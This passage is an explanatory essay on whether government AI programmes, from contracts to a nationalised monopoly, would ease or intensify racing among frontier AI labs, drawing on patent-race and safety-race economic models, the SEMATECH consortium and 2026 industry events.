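# Would a Government AI Programme Reduce or Intensify the Race Among AI Companies?

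## What a government AI programme is and what it means for AI companies to race

A government AI programme is any publicly directed effort to develop advanced AI, from a grant to one company up to a single state-run project that replaces every private one. Governments already fund AI companies and buy from them, and some people want to combine the leading companies in one national effort. Supporters and critics disagree about how that would affect competition among those companies. A programme could pool research that rivals now each pay for separately. But public money can also give companies more to gain or lose, and a state laboratory would add another competitor.

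The race is between labs, which are companies or public bodies that train AI models at the frontier of capability. In late 2026 the main American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In September all five, along with the chip maker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page safety pact that Basu (2026) describes as industry self-regulation in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judges that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. Several labs openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most mental work, as Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. AI that matches or exceeds human ability in all areas is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

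Building such systems takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan divides a lab's compute among three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. All three use the same chips, so a lab that wants to improve its models' capabilities faster has to take compute from customers or from safety research.

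### What counts as racing

A lab races when it moves faster, or spends less on safety, than it would if it had no rival to beat. Nobody can observe how a lab would behave without its rivals, so Gan compares racing labs with labs under a common rule, a limit that binds every lab at once. The rule fixes the research share, the part of compute that goes into making models more capable, at the level that best serves the labs' joint interest. In Gan's scenario, whose numbers are illustrative and not estimates, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under the common rule, they take 69 months.

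In Gan's equations, a single lab with no rivals would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule, so the two baselines agree. The public might want a different pace, because both baselines are based only on the labs' own gains and losses, not those of their customers or everyone else a catastrophe would hurt. A programme could therefore end racing completely and still develop AI too fast, or too slowly if the benefits to customers are large.

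Rivalry does not always make labs careless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns of a commercial "race to the bottom" but says his company set out to start a "race to the top", in which labs compete on safety. For example, he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then usually take more interest in that practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this use of recruitment but doubts the wider strategy, because Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which pushes its rivals to go faster. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place.

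Speed matters for safety because protections take time to build. In Gan's model, danger grows with capability while knowledge of how to control AI accumulates over time, so a faster lab knows less about control when it reaches each dangerous level. This argument fails if researchers learn nothing in the extra months, since delay then only prolongs exposure to risky systems. Largely for this reason, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when he considered models too weak to learn from.

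### Signs that labs are racing

One sign of a race, and the easiest to measure, is the time between frontier model releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and its next pair of models seven weeks later, on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But release dates can mislead, because companies sometimes hold models back. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, so its releases lagged its training by months. A short interval may also only mean that the technology is advancing quickly.

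The gap between rivals is probably a better guide to the pressure on them. Amodei says this gap is rarely more than a few months among American frontier companies, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). That is why he calls Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment, "very substantial". Anthropic also warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors. Tech Trenches fairly objects that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start training, so outsiders cannot check that the delay took place.

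A second sign is the share of resources that goes to safety, but the public evidence on this is poor. Gan assumes that a lab at full speed puts 50% of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety, but these are inputs to a model. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but gives no number. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, then disbanded the team in 2024. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites reporting that OpenAI broke the promise.

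Even an honestly reported safety share would have to be considered alongside a lab's speed. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the racing labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. Risk still falls, but by less than it would if the labs had not sped up.

The number of independent frontier labs depends on which developers qualify. There are two by Alberto's standard, five if every model developer that signed the accord counts, and more if the Chinese labs are added. This number describes the conditions for a race but is weak evidence of how intensely the labs are competing.

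Last, there is duplicated research, which is work that several labs each pay for although one result would serve them all. Training runs can be duplicated in this way. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer of the Qwen models that all came out at nearly the same time in November 2026. OpenAI's best new model matched Anthropic's on the ECI, a composite index of capability. Each company had paid for its own training to reach roughly the same level.

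It is hard to say how much of the labs' parallel work is wasted, because they also try different methods. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) lists reduced innovation among the possible downsides of having fewer projects. Reducing duplication is also a separate aim from slowing development. Compute used to repeat a rival's work does not advance the frontier, so a programme that ended the repetition would free compute that its managers could use to go faster.

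### Five forms of programme

A government AI programme's effect on racing depends on how it changes the number of rivals, their resources, and the prize. The prize is what a lab gains from arriving first, beyond what it would have earned anyway.

The least extensive form of government AI programme is funding or contracts for existing labs. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, finds governments from the United States to India using equity stakes, subsidies, procurement and grants of compute. The number of competing labs stays the same, or is higher than it would otherwise be if public money keeps a weak lab in business. Recipients have more to spend, and being ahead becomes more valuable if the biggest contracts go to the leading lab.

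In a consortium, companies run a joint research body but still compete in the market. The number of rivals stays the same, and each gets more out of its research budget because the members split the cost of shared results. The reward for winning the race remains, although it is harder for a company to get ahead in areas where members share research.

A government can also build a public lab alongside the companies. The lab becomes another rival, and it brings in public money while competing for the same scarce chips and staff. The companies still have the same prize to race for, unless the lab gives away what they hoped to sell.

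A centralised project absorbs or replaces the separate domestic frontier labs and combines their staff and compute. This removes most of the incentive to beat another domestic lab, though the incentive to beat a foreign country remains. Centralisation alone does not stop investors from founding a new lab or unhappy researchers from leaving to join it.

A centralised project with a legal monopoly has no domestic rivals, because the law prevents anyone outside it from using their resources for frontier training. The only thing left to compete for domestically is control of the project itself. Some racing could continue even then, because teams inside one project may compete with each other, as Hadshar and Davidson point out.

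### Where the question came from

The best-known account of a state-led effort is *The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that the United States would have some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He did not think this required literal nationalisation. The labs might have a relationship with the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies. The result would fall somewhere between a consortium and a centralised project.

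Much of Aschenbrenner's case concerns spies and the chain of command, but part of it concerns racing. He expected competition to keep private labs from slowing down during the most dangerous period, and at least some of them to be willing to neglect safety. A country with a lead could use part of it to proceed more carefully, but only if its labs acted together, and he doubted that regulation could move fast enough to make them. He presented this mainly as a forecast, and wrote that whether the project would turn out well was a separate matter.

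The first notable official proposal instead emphasised racing. On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that the top one was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the American effort that built the atomic bomb. A freelance journalist writing in The Obsolete Newsletter objected the same day that the evidence behind the proposal was thin. The comparison still caught on. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that by February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

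Hadshar and Davidson published their paper in December 2024, a few weeks after the Commission's report, asking whether the West should have just one AGI project. They leaned towards no, with much uncertainty.

As of early December 2026, no government has merged the frontier labs. Anthropic instead listed its shares on Nasdaq in November. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), published on 30 October, calls for a step that no government had yet taken. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that AGI might be better as a government project but that this did not look likely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. The largest new American programme, the Genesis Mission, applies AI to scientific research and leaves the labs separate. The White House accord is not a programme, since it develops nothing.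 It also does not set a common rule on pace, because, as Gan notes, it carries no penalties and does not address how fast labs develop.

Public ownership of AI companies has become more politically realistic. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* reports that in mid-2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% stakes in the big AI companies, and President Trump said he would look into government shareholdings. Stakes of that size could affect the race, because an owner of half of every lab gains little when one lab beats another. Whether the government would slow the companies down depends on how much control came with its shares and what it wanted from the industry.

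### The race among companies and the race among states

The Commission was worried about China, so its proposal belongs to a race among states, which differs from the race among companies. Companies compete for customers and market leadership, while states, on the view that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine, compete for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other country.

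Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the argument for a race among states as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best move leaves both worse off. If both sides hold back, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these payoffs for states, because a catastrophe would hurt the winner too and because one country's racing makes its opponent more likely to race.

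A government programme can change the race among companies while worsening the race among states. Barnett and Scher list "corporate racing" among the drawbacks of today's light regulation, and "arms race" among the drawbacks of a US national project. Rivalry between states also affects the race among companies. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, but Trump rejected it for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Without government support, the companies have trouble agreeing on a pace because some forms of coordination between competitors are, in Amodei's words, "legally challenging".

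The small American lead over China also limits how long American labs could wait for one another. Amodei estimates that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, even a programme that ended the race among American companies would probably need an agreement with China to allow a slowdown that long.

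## How the number of competing labs changes their speed and caution

Some forms of programme would leave fewer labs at the frontier, and their supporters expect that labs would race less if there were fewer of them. Economists have studied versions of this claim since the late 1970s, first for patents and more recently for AI. Most of their models support it, but the size of the effect depends heavily on a few assumptions.

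### Patent races

In a patent race, several firms look for the same invention and only the first to find it gets paid. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) presents one of the earliest models. Each of n identical firms pays a sum at the start. A bigger payment gives the firm a higher chance of success in any month, though beyond some point each extra dollar adds less. The first to succeed takes a prize of known value.

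In Loury's model, firms spend more than a planner in charge of all of them would choose. Suppose two firms are competing for an invention worth $100 million. One of them can spend another $5 million to raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points, eight of which come from its rival's chance. The firm would make the investment because its expected winnings rise by $10 million, but a planner would not, because the two firms' combined expected winnings rise by only $2 million.

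The same reasoning applies to entry. A newcomer counts its own chance of winning and ignores how much it lowers everyone else's, so too many firms join. But Loury's planner values the invention at what the winner earns. If the public gains far more than that, competing firms could still be spending too little.

In Loury's model, each firm spends less as more rivals join, because it is less likely to recover its upfront spending. The invention still arrives sooner because more firms are trying. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, reversed the result for the individual firm by assuming that firms pay running costs until one of them wins. More rivals still lower each firm's chance of winning, but they also shorten how long it has to pay, and on balance each firm tries harder.

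An AI lab has both kinds of cost, because it commits to data centres in advance and pays for staff and electricity month by month. So patent theory predicts fairly firmly that with more labs the first success will come sooner, but it leaves open whether each lab would put in more or less effort than before.

### Trading safety for speed

The firms in these models can lose only money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds a danger that grows when competitors take less care. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

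A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all n teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it runs an extra risk ε of disaster. Teams stop lowering their safety level when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1.

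When μ and e both equal 1, two teams settle on a safety level of one half and five teams settle on one fifth, so the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. A team in a crowded field would probably lose anyway, so it has less to protect by being careful.

Enmity has the same effect in this formula as the number of teams. If enmity falls to one half, the risk is 60% with five teams and zero with two. So a programme that made labs mind each other's success less could achieve part of a merger's reduction in risk without reducing the number of labs.

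Surprisingly, risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If each team learns its own capability, the risk with two teams rises from 50% to 67%, because teams that find out they are weak cut safety to compensate. If every team can also see the others' capabilities, the leader can be careful without losing its lead when it is far ahead, but not when the runner-up is close. Whether this is riskier than each team knowing only its own capability depends on μ and e.

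Adding teams can lower the risk, contrary to the general rule, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take large risks, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five. AI labs probably do not fit this case well, because they can study each other's released models, although companies sometimes do not release their best ones. When capabilities are public, adding teams always raises the risk in this model.

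The information result is less secure. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can keep adjusting their speed. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm is above a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate but more slowly than the firms can develop AI. The firms may race at full speed for ever, or they may pace themselves, with the leader advancing to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pausing until the threshold or its rival catches up.

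According to Gan's summary of this work, hidden capabilities make such pacing harder to sustain, which is roughly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. This is probably because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety only once. Such a team can use knowledge of a rival only to judge how much safety it needs to cut, whereas a firm that can respond later can also use it to check that the rival is waiting.

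Fudenberg and Koh's result also means that the number of labs does not determine how they behave, since the same two firms with the same technology may race or pace. They can race perpetually if the risk is low, but not if it is high. When the danger rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains possible even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

### The racing hurdle

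Gan calculates a lab's "racing hurdle", which is how much catastrophe risk would have to fall for a competing lab to accept one more month of delay. A lab with a high hurdle turns down most opportunities to wait, so it develops faster.

Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which adds up the monthly risk of catastrophe over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stood to gain. A lab's payoff is therefore

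exp(−H) × exp(−rT) × (B + Πp)

where the symbols have these meanings:

- T is the month in which the lab finishes, and r is the monthly discount rate, so exp(−rT) is the loss of value from waiting.
- B is what the lab is worth if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins.
- Π is the prize, and p is the lab's probability of winning it.

The hurdle also depends on three more quantities. N is the number of labs. The prize share, π, is the prize divided by the labs' combined value including the prize, or Π/(Π + NB). The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of 0.075, a month's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's lead by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three were level.

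Suppose N labs are level and one speeds up enough to finish a month earlier. Let V be the cumulative hazard removed when every lab waits a month. Gan assumes that each lab's work carries 1/N of the industry's danger, so the faster lab adds V/N to the hazard. All N labs suffer from this increase, but the faster lab counts only its own loss. Gan calls the loss it ignores the hazard externality.

In return, the lab gets a gain of r, because its payoff arrives a month sooner, and a better chance at the prize. From a starting probability of 1/N, a month's lead adds κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying this by the prize Π and dividing by the lab's current expected worth of B + Π/N gives a proportional gain of κ(N−1)π/N. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this second benefit, because one of the labs gets the prize in any case and the lead only transfers expected winnings between rivals. The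 same kind of transfer makes Loury's firms overspend.

The lab stops speeding up when the danger it counts equals what it gains:

V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing hurdle:

V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together. Because no lab falls behind a rival and the industry counts all of V, the hurdle is only r. The racing formula also reduces to r when N = 1, so a lab with no rivals would keep the same slow pace.

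For three labs, Gan sets r at 0.25% a month and π at 0.50. Discounting contributes 0.25% a month to the hurdle, the hazard externality 0.50%, and the contest for the prize 7.5%. The total is 8.3% a month, about 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. These percentages measure cumulative hazard, so when the probability of catastrophe is 75%, a lab with this hurdle will wait a month only if that lowers the probability by at least about two percentage points.

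### From one lab to five

An additional lab raises both parts of the hurdle because each lab bears a smaller share of the danger and has one more rival whose chances of winning it can take. The prize share falls as N grows because the labs' total worth is larger, but the fall is too small to offset the extra rival. The table shows the formula's results for a prize three times as large as B alongside Gan's outcomes. The months are again counted from automated machine-learning engineering to superhuman science.

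| Number of labs | Prize share π | Nr (% a month) | κ(N−1)π (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Months taken | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, or any number under a common rule | – | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two | 0.60 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three | 0.50 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four | 0.43 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
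| Five | 0.38 | 1.25 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Removing the last rival lowers the probability of catastrophe the most. Going from two labs to one lowers it by 47 percentage points, going from three to two lowers it by 22, and going from five to four doesn't change it. A partial merger would therefore reduce the risk much less than a complete one, especially if many labs were competing beforehand.

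Fairly small changes in the hurdle change the research share a great deal, but they change the time to finish less. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, and a lab that slows down has more chips when it reaches each later stage, because its compute doubles every six months. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays the finish only from 18 months to 22.1.

The rows for four and five labs are the least believable. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so a lab that puts 95% of its compute into capability research has none left for customers. This is possible in the model because a lab's payoff excludes customer revenue, but a real company would have to justify giving up all its sales to its investors.

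### What Gan assumes

Much of the three-lab row consists of inputs to the model, so the model's own contribution is the comparison between rows. The 18 months, the 75% and the choice of three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then picks the value of κ that makes three competing labs choose his assumed research share of 50%. He also assumes the discount rate, the prize share and the growth of compute. The rate at which safety knowledge builds up depends on another AI Futures Project judgment, that outside risk assessments and government risk caps would together cut the probability of catastrophe to 40%.

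Gan sets κ at 0.075 on the assumption that three labs produce the full-speed race. Suppose Alberto is right that only OpenAI and Anthropic really count. If those two are already racing at full speed, a head start must matter more to them than Gan assumes, and κ would have to be about 0.13 with his other inputs. The table's two-lab row, which shows a moderate pace, would then understate how fast they are racing.

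The main case's 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed is at the high end of published estimates, so Gan repeats the exercise with 25%. Three racing labs then have a hurdle of 1.7% a month, 6.9 times the hurdle under a common rule. The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 3.8%, a drop of 21 points, compared with 69 points in the main case. Putting the lower figures into the same formula gives a hurdle of about 1.1% for two labs and a little over 2% for four. Extra labs therefore still push towards speed, but having fewer labs reduces the danger by less because there is less of it to begin with.

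The lower figure also changes the main cause of the race. In the main case, removing only the contest for the prize would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Keeping the contest but making each lab count all the danger it adds would cut it to 33%. Gan averages over the order in which he removes the two forces, and attributes 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule to the contest. With a 25% risk at full speed, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the hazard externality, the danger that labs add but don't count, accounts for more than half.

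If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, labs in the model move fast even without a contest between them. Each lab counts only a third of the danger, so the danger is too small for it to give up even the modest benefit of finishing earlier. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites report median estimates of 5% to 10%. He argues that his number should be higher because it applies only to a world in which labs go through this period at full speed. That is reasonable, but people who accept the survey figures as the risk at full speed should expect little safety benefit from merging labs.

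Reducing the advantage of a head start could also slow the race. If κ is halved, so that a head start helps half as much, three labs take 29.4 months and the probability of catastrophe is 49%. This is slightly better than the result of removing one of the three labs.

### One pool of resources, divided

In Gan's model, each additional lab brings its own compute, so a larger industry also has more chips. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, get a similar result with the industry's total resources fixed. Firms in their model divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms split the same total, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

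This supports Gan by showing that a fragmented industry can be dangerous even without more chips, because firms respond to additional rivals by changing how they use what they already have.

The three economists also identify a critical market size. Firms in smaller markets expect to gain from reaching AGI, while firms in larger markets race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

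An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of bringing the winner a gain of 10 and a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, with a loss of 10 for every firm. Even the winner has an expected loss of 2 (4 minus 6), so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that stays out while others race has an expected loss of 6. If it enters with a one in four chance of winning, its expected loss is 5. Entering is therefore better, and the same calculation applies to every other firm.

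If an industry is in this position, its firms would welcome a rule that stopped all of them. Bueno de Mesquita suggests this could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in development. The critical size also determines whether giving each firm more resources, for example through subsidies, makes catastrophe more or less likely.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion about the timing of deployment. Each player in that model chooses between deploying now and letting a rival go first. The harm from a catastrophe counts equally against both options, so even a much larger catastrophe would not make anyone wait. In Gan's model, danger does restrain labs, because each lab's own speed adds to it. The two models differ on whether one lab's waiting makes the world safer. If a rival would soon deploy an equally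 dangerous system, waiting achieves little, and the case for reducing the number of labs is stronger.

### Assumptions that change the result

When Gan's table goes from three labs to two, the third lab's compute disappears, as if a government had shut the company and left its data centres idle. In a merger, the remaining lab would keep the chips. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who use a fixed pool, come closer to describing a merger.

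In Gan's equations, the extra chips make little difference to speed because the hurdle contains no term for compute. A merged lab with twice the chips could finish on the same date with half the research share, and it would have no reason to finish sooner. But this result follows from Gan leaving customers out of the payoff. A company with more chips than its customers urgently need would find it cheaper to move some into research, so pooled compute could well speed up a real lab. The merged lab could also use the extra chips for safety research, which Gan's labs cannot do because he fixes their safety share.

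The main version of the model also assumes that four labs working at a given pace are together no more dangerous than three. Gan uses this assumption to isolate the effect on incentives, but it is odd, since each additional lab trains its own systems and any of them could go wrong. In a variant, he gives every lab a fixed amount of danger, so a fourth lab adds to the total. Each lab's hurdle is then 7.5% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five.

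In the variant, once there are three labs, each may slow down slightly as more join. In Gan's calculations, total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five, because there are more places for a catastrophe to start. A merger that took the industry from five labs to four could therefore make the public safer even as each remaining lab races a little harder. This variant seems more realistic than the main version, and under it the case for fewer labs depends less on what makes each lab hurry.

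In all these models, safety only slows a company down, but customers sometimes pay for it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells AI access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, cost these businesses money through lost reputation or penalties. Both the provider and the businesses can pay for additional safety training.

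Competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, and the effect is stronger when their products are more alike. The prospect of taking sales from rivals also makes firms overspend in patent races, but here the excess spending goes to safety.

This is of limited help with frontier labs. A lab is in the position of the provider, which may invest too little because the businesses that benefit do not fully pay it for the improvement. Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it is not evidence that competition among providers would make them safer. He also deliberately limits the model to everyday errors. Customers can leave a company whose chatbot embarrasses them, but a catastrophe of the kind Gan has in mind might leave no market in which customers could punish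 a company. Competition could therefore improve safety where customers notice it while reducing effort on risks they don't notice.

Rivalry can make companies either rush or wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms deploy AI whose safety is uncertain. If being first brings a large advantage, firms deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience at no cost to itself, so that too few firms enter the market. The frontier labs look more like the first case, since their models are similar and they tend to release them at about the same time. Waiting is more plausible for companies deciding whether to adopt AI in a risky use, such as medicine.

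The gap between labs in the race may matter as much as their number. Vickers's 1985 Oxford thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*, criticised the early patent models because each firm chooses its effort at the start and cannot adjust it as the race unfolds. The labs in Gan's model also choose a single research share for the whole period. Vickers studied races with several stages, in which firms can see who is ahead. They compete hardest when they are close together and have few stages left. Once one firm has a lead, effort can fall markedly, and in some of the races he analysed with Christopher Harris, the firm behind gives up.

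By that standard the American labs are in the most intense kind of race, since Amodei puts the gap between them at no more than a few months. By the same standard, two mergers that each removed one lab could have opposite effects. A merger of the two leaders might leave the others too far behind to be worth racing against, while a merger that let two weaker labs catch up with the leader would probably intensify the race.

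## Shared research among companies that stay rivals

A research consortium, unlike a merger, keeps all its members in the race. Whether they do more or less research as a result depends largely on how much of each company's work would have reached its rivals anyway.

### Two firms and a spillover

The standard model comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms sell the same product. Each decides how much research to do, x, and then how much to sell. Research makes production cheaper, so firm 1's cost per unit is

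A − x₁ − βx₂

A is the cost without any research, and β is the spillover, the share of the benefit from a rival's research that a firm gets without paying. The spillover ranges from β = 0, where the firms learn nothing from each other, to β = 1, where each gains as much from its rival's research as from its own. Research costs a firm γx²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The product sells at a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity the two firms sell.

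When firm 1 does one more unit of research, its own unit cost falls by 1 and firm 2's falls by β. In this market a firm's sales respond twice as strongly to its own costs as to its rival's, so firm 2's sales change in proportion to 2β − 1. Firm 2 gains when β is above one half, but loses when β is below one half because facing a lower-cost rival hurts it more than the free knowledge helps.

Firms that set their research budgets separately ignore this effect on the rival. Firms that set them together, to maximise their joint profit, count it. They therefore do less research than before when β is below one half and more when it is above:

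- Separate budgets: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- Joint budgets: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

If a − A = 1 and 4.5bγ = 10, cooperation lowers each firm's research from about 0.23 to 0.14 when β = 0.2, but raises it from about 0.15 to 0.27 when β = 0.8.

In the case above, the firms agree only on budgets, and knowledge leaks between them at the same rate as before. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) also studied joint ventures whose members share all their results. According to Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited*, the theory predicts that such a venture produces the most usable research of any arrangement if the members set their contributions together, but the least if each decides alone, because each can benefit from the others' research without doing its own.

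Setting β to 1 in the formulas above roughly models these ventures. In the table, usable research is a firm's own research plus what it receives from the other firm.

| Arrangement | Research per firm, β = 0.2 | Usable research, β = 0.2 | Research per firm, β = 0.8 | Usable research, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets, no extra sharing | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Joint budgets, no extra sharing | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
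| Everything shared, separate budgets | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Everything shared, joint budgets | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Full sharing with joint budgets is well ahead in both cases. Full sharing with separate budgets comes last at β = 0.8, but at β = 0.2 firms that coordinate without sharing do even less, so which arrangement comes last depends on the details of the model.

In the model, one firm's research always adds to the other's, so the two never pay for the same result twice. The model therefore describes how cooperation changes the firms' incentives. Any savings from avoiding duplicate work would be additional.

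It also treats research as good for the public. A planner who cared about the firms and their customers would choose a research level of 0.40 at β = 0.2 and 1.5 at β = 0.8, far more than the firms choose at either spillover under any arrangement. If faster AI research also raises the risk of a catastrophe, as in Gan's model, a consortium that moves labs towards the planner's level could leave the public worse off.

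### What SEMATECH saved

Fourteen American chipmakers formed the SEMATECH consortium in 1987, when they were losing market share to Japanese producers. The consortium spent about $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid just under half. Each member owed 1% of its chip sales, but no less than $1 million and no more than $15 million, and lent engineers to a shared site in Austin, Texas. The members kept their own laboratories and continued to compete for sales.

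Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, estimated how SEMATECH affected its members' total research spending, including their dues. They reasoned that spending should rise, by at most 1% of sales, if SEMATECH committed companies to widely useful research that each would otherwise have left to the others, and should fall if it spared them from repeating each other's work.

Their sample had 71 companies, including six of the fourteen members, and 689 yearly observations from 1970 to 1993. They compared members with non-members, allowing for each company's age and usual research intensity and for good and bad years in the industry. Members' ratio of research to sales fell by one to two percentage points.

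Irwin and Klenow used the 1.4 points to estimate that the members in the sample, which spent $2.2 billion on research in 1991, would have spent about $2.5 billion without SEMATECH. That is a cut of roughly 12% for the members, or 9% for all the companies in the sample. Irwin and Klenow concluded that members were getting the same knowledge for less money. They also asked the members directly, but only five replied. Three reported no effect on their research budgets and two reported savings.

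This estimate is uncertain. Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data but could not reproduce many of the results. Irwin and Klenow had swapped the labels on two sets of regressions, and one published effect of −1.04 points was −0.01 when recalculated. A version that gave larger companies more weight still showed a cut of about 1.5 points. Twelve of the 71 companies neither made nor designed semiconductors. Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and five more years of data, but the margins of error stayed large. They think SEMATECH probably reduced members' research spending "somewhat".

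They also object that lower spending does not prove less duplication. Firms that coordinate their budgets when spillovers are low also cut research, as in the drop from 0.23 to 0.14 above, and they learn less as a result. The distinction would matter a great deal for AI, because labs that restrain their research together advance more slowly, whereas avoiding repeated work can save them money without slowing them down.

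After government funding ended in 1996, the member companies contributed more to the consortium than they had before, which is perhaps the best evidence that they valued it.

### Why some Japanese consortia raised spending

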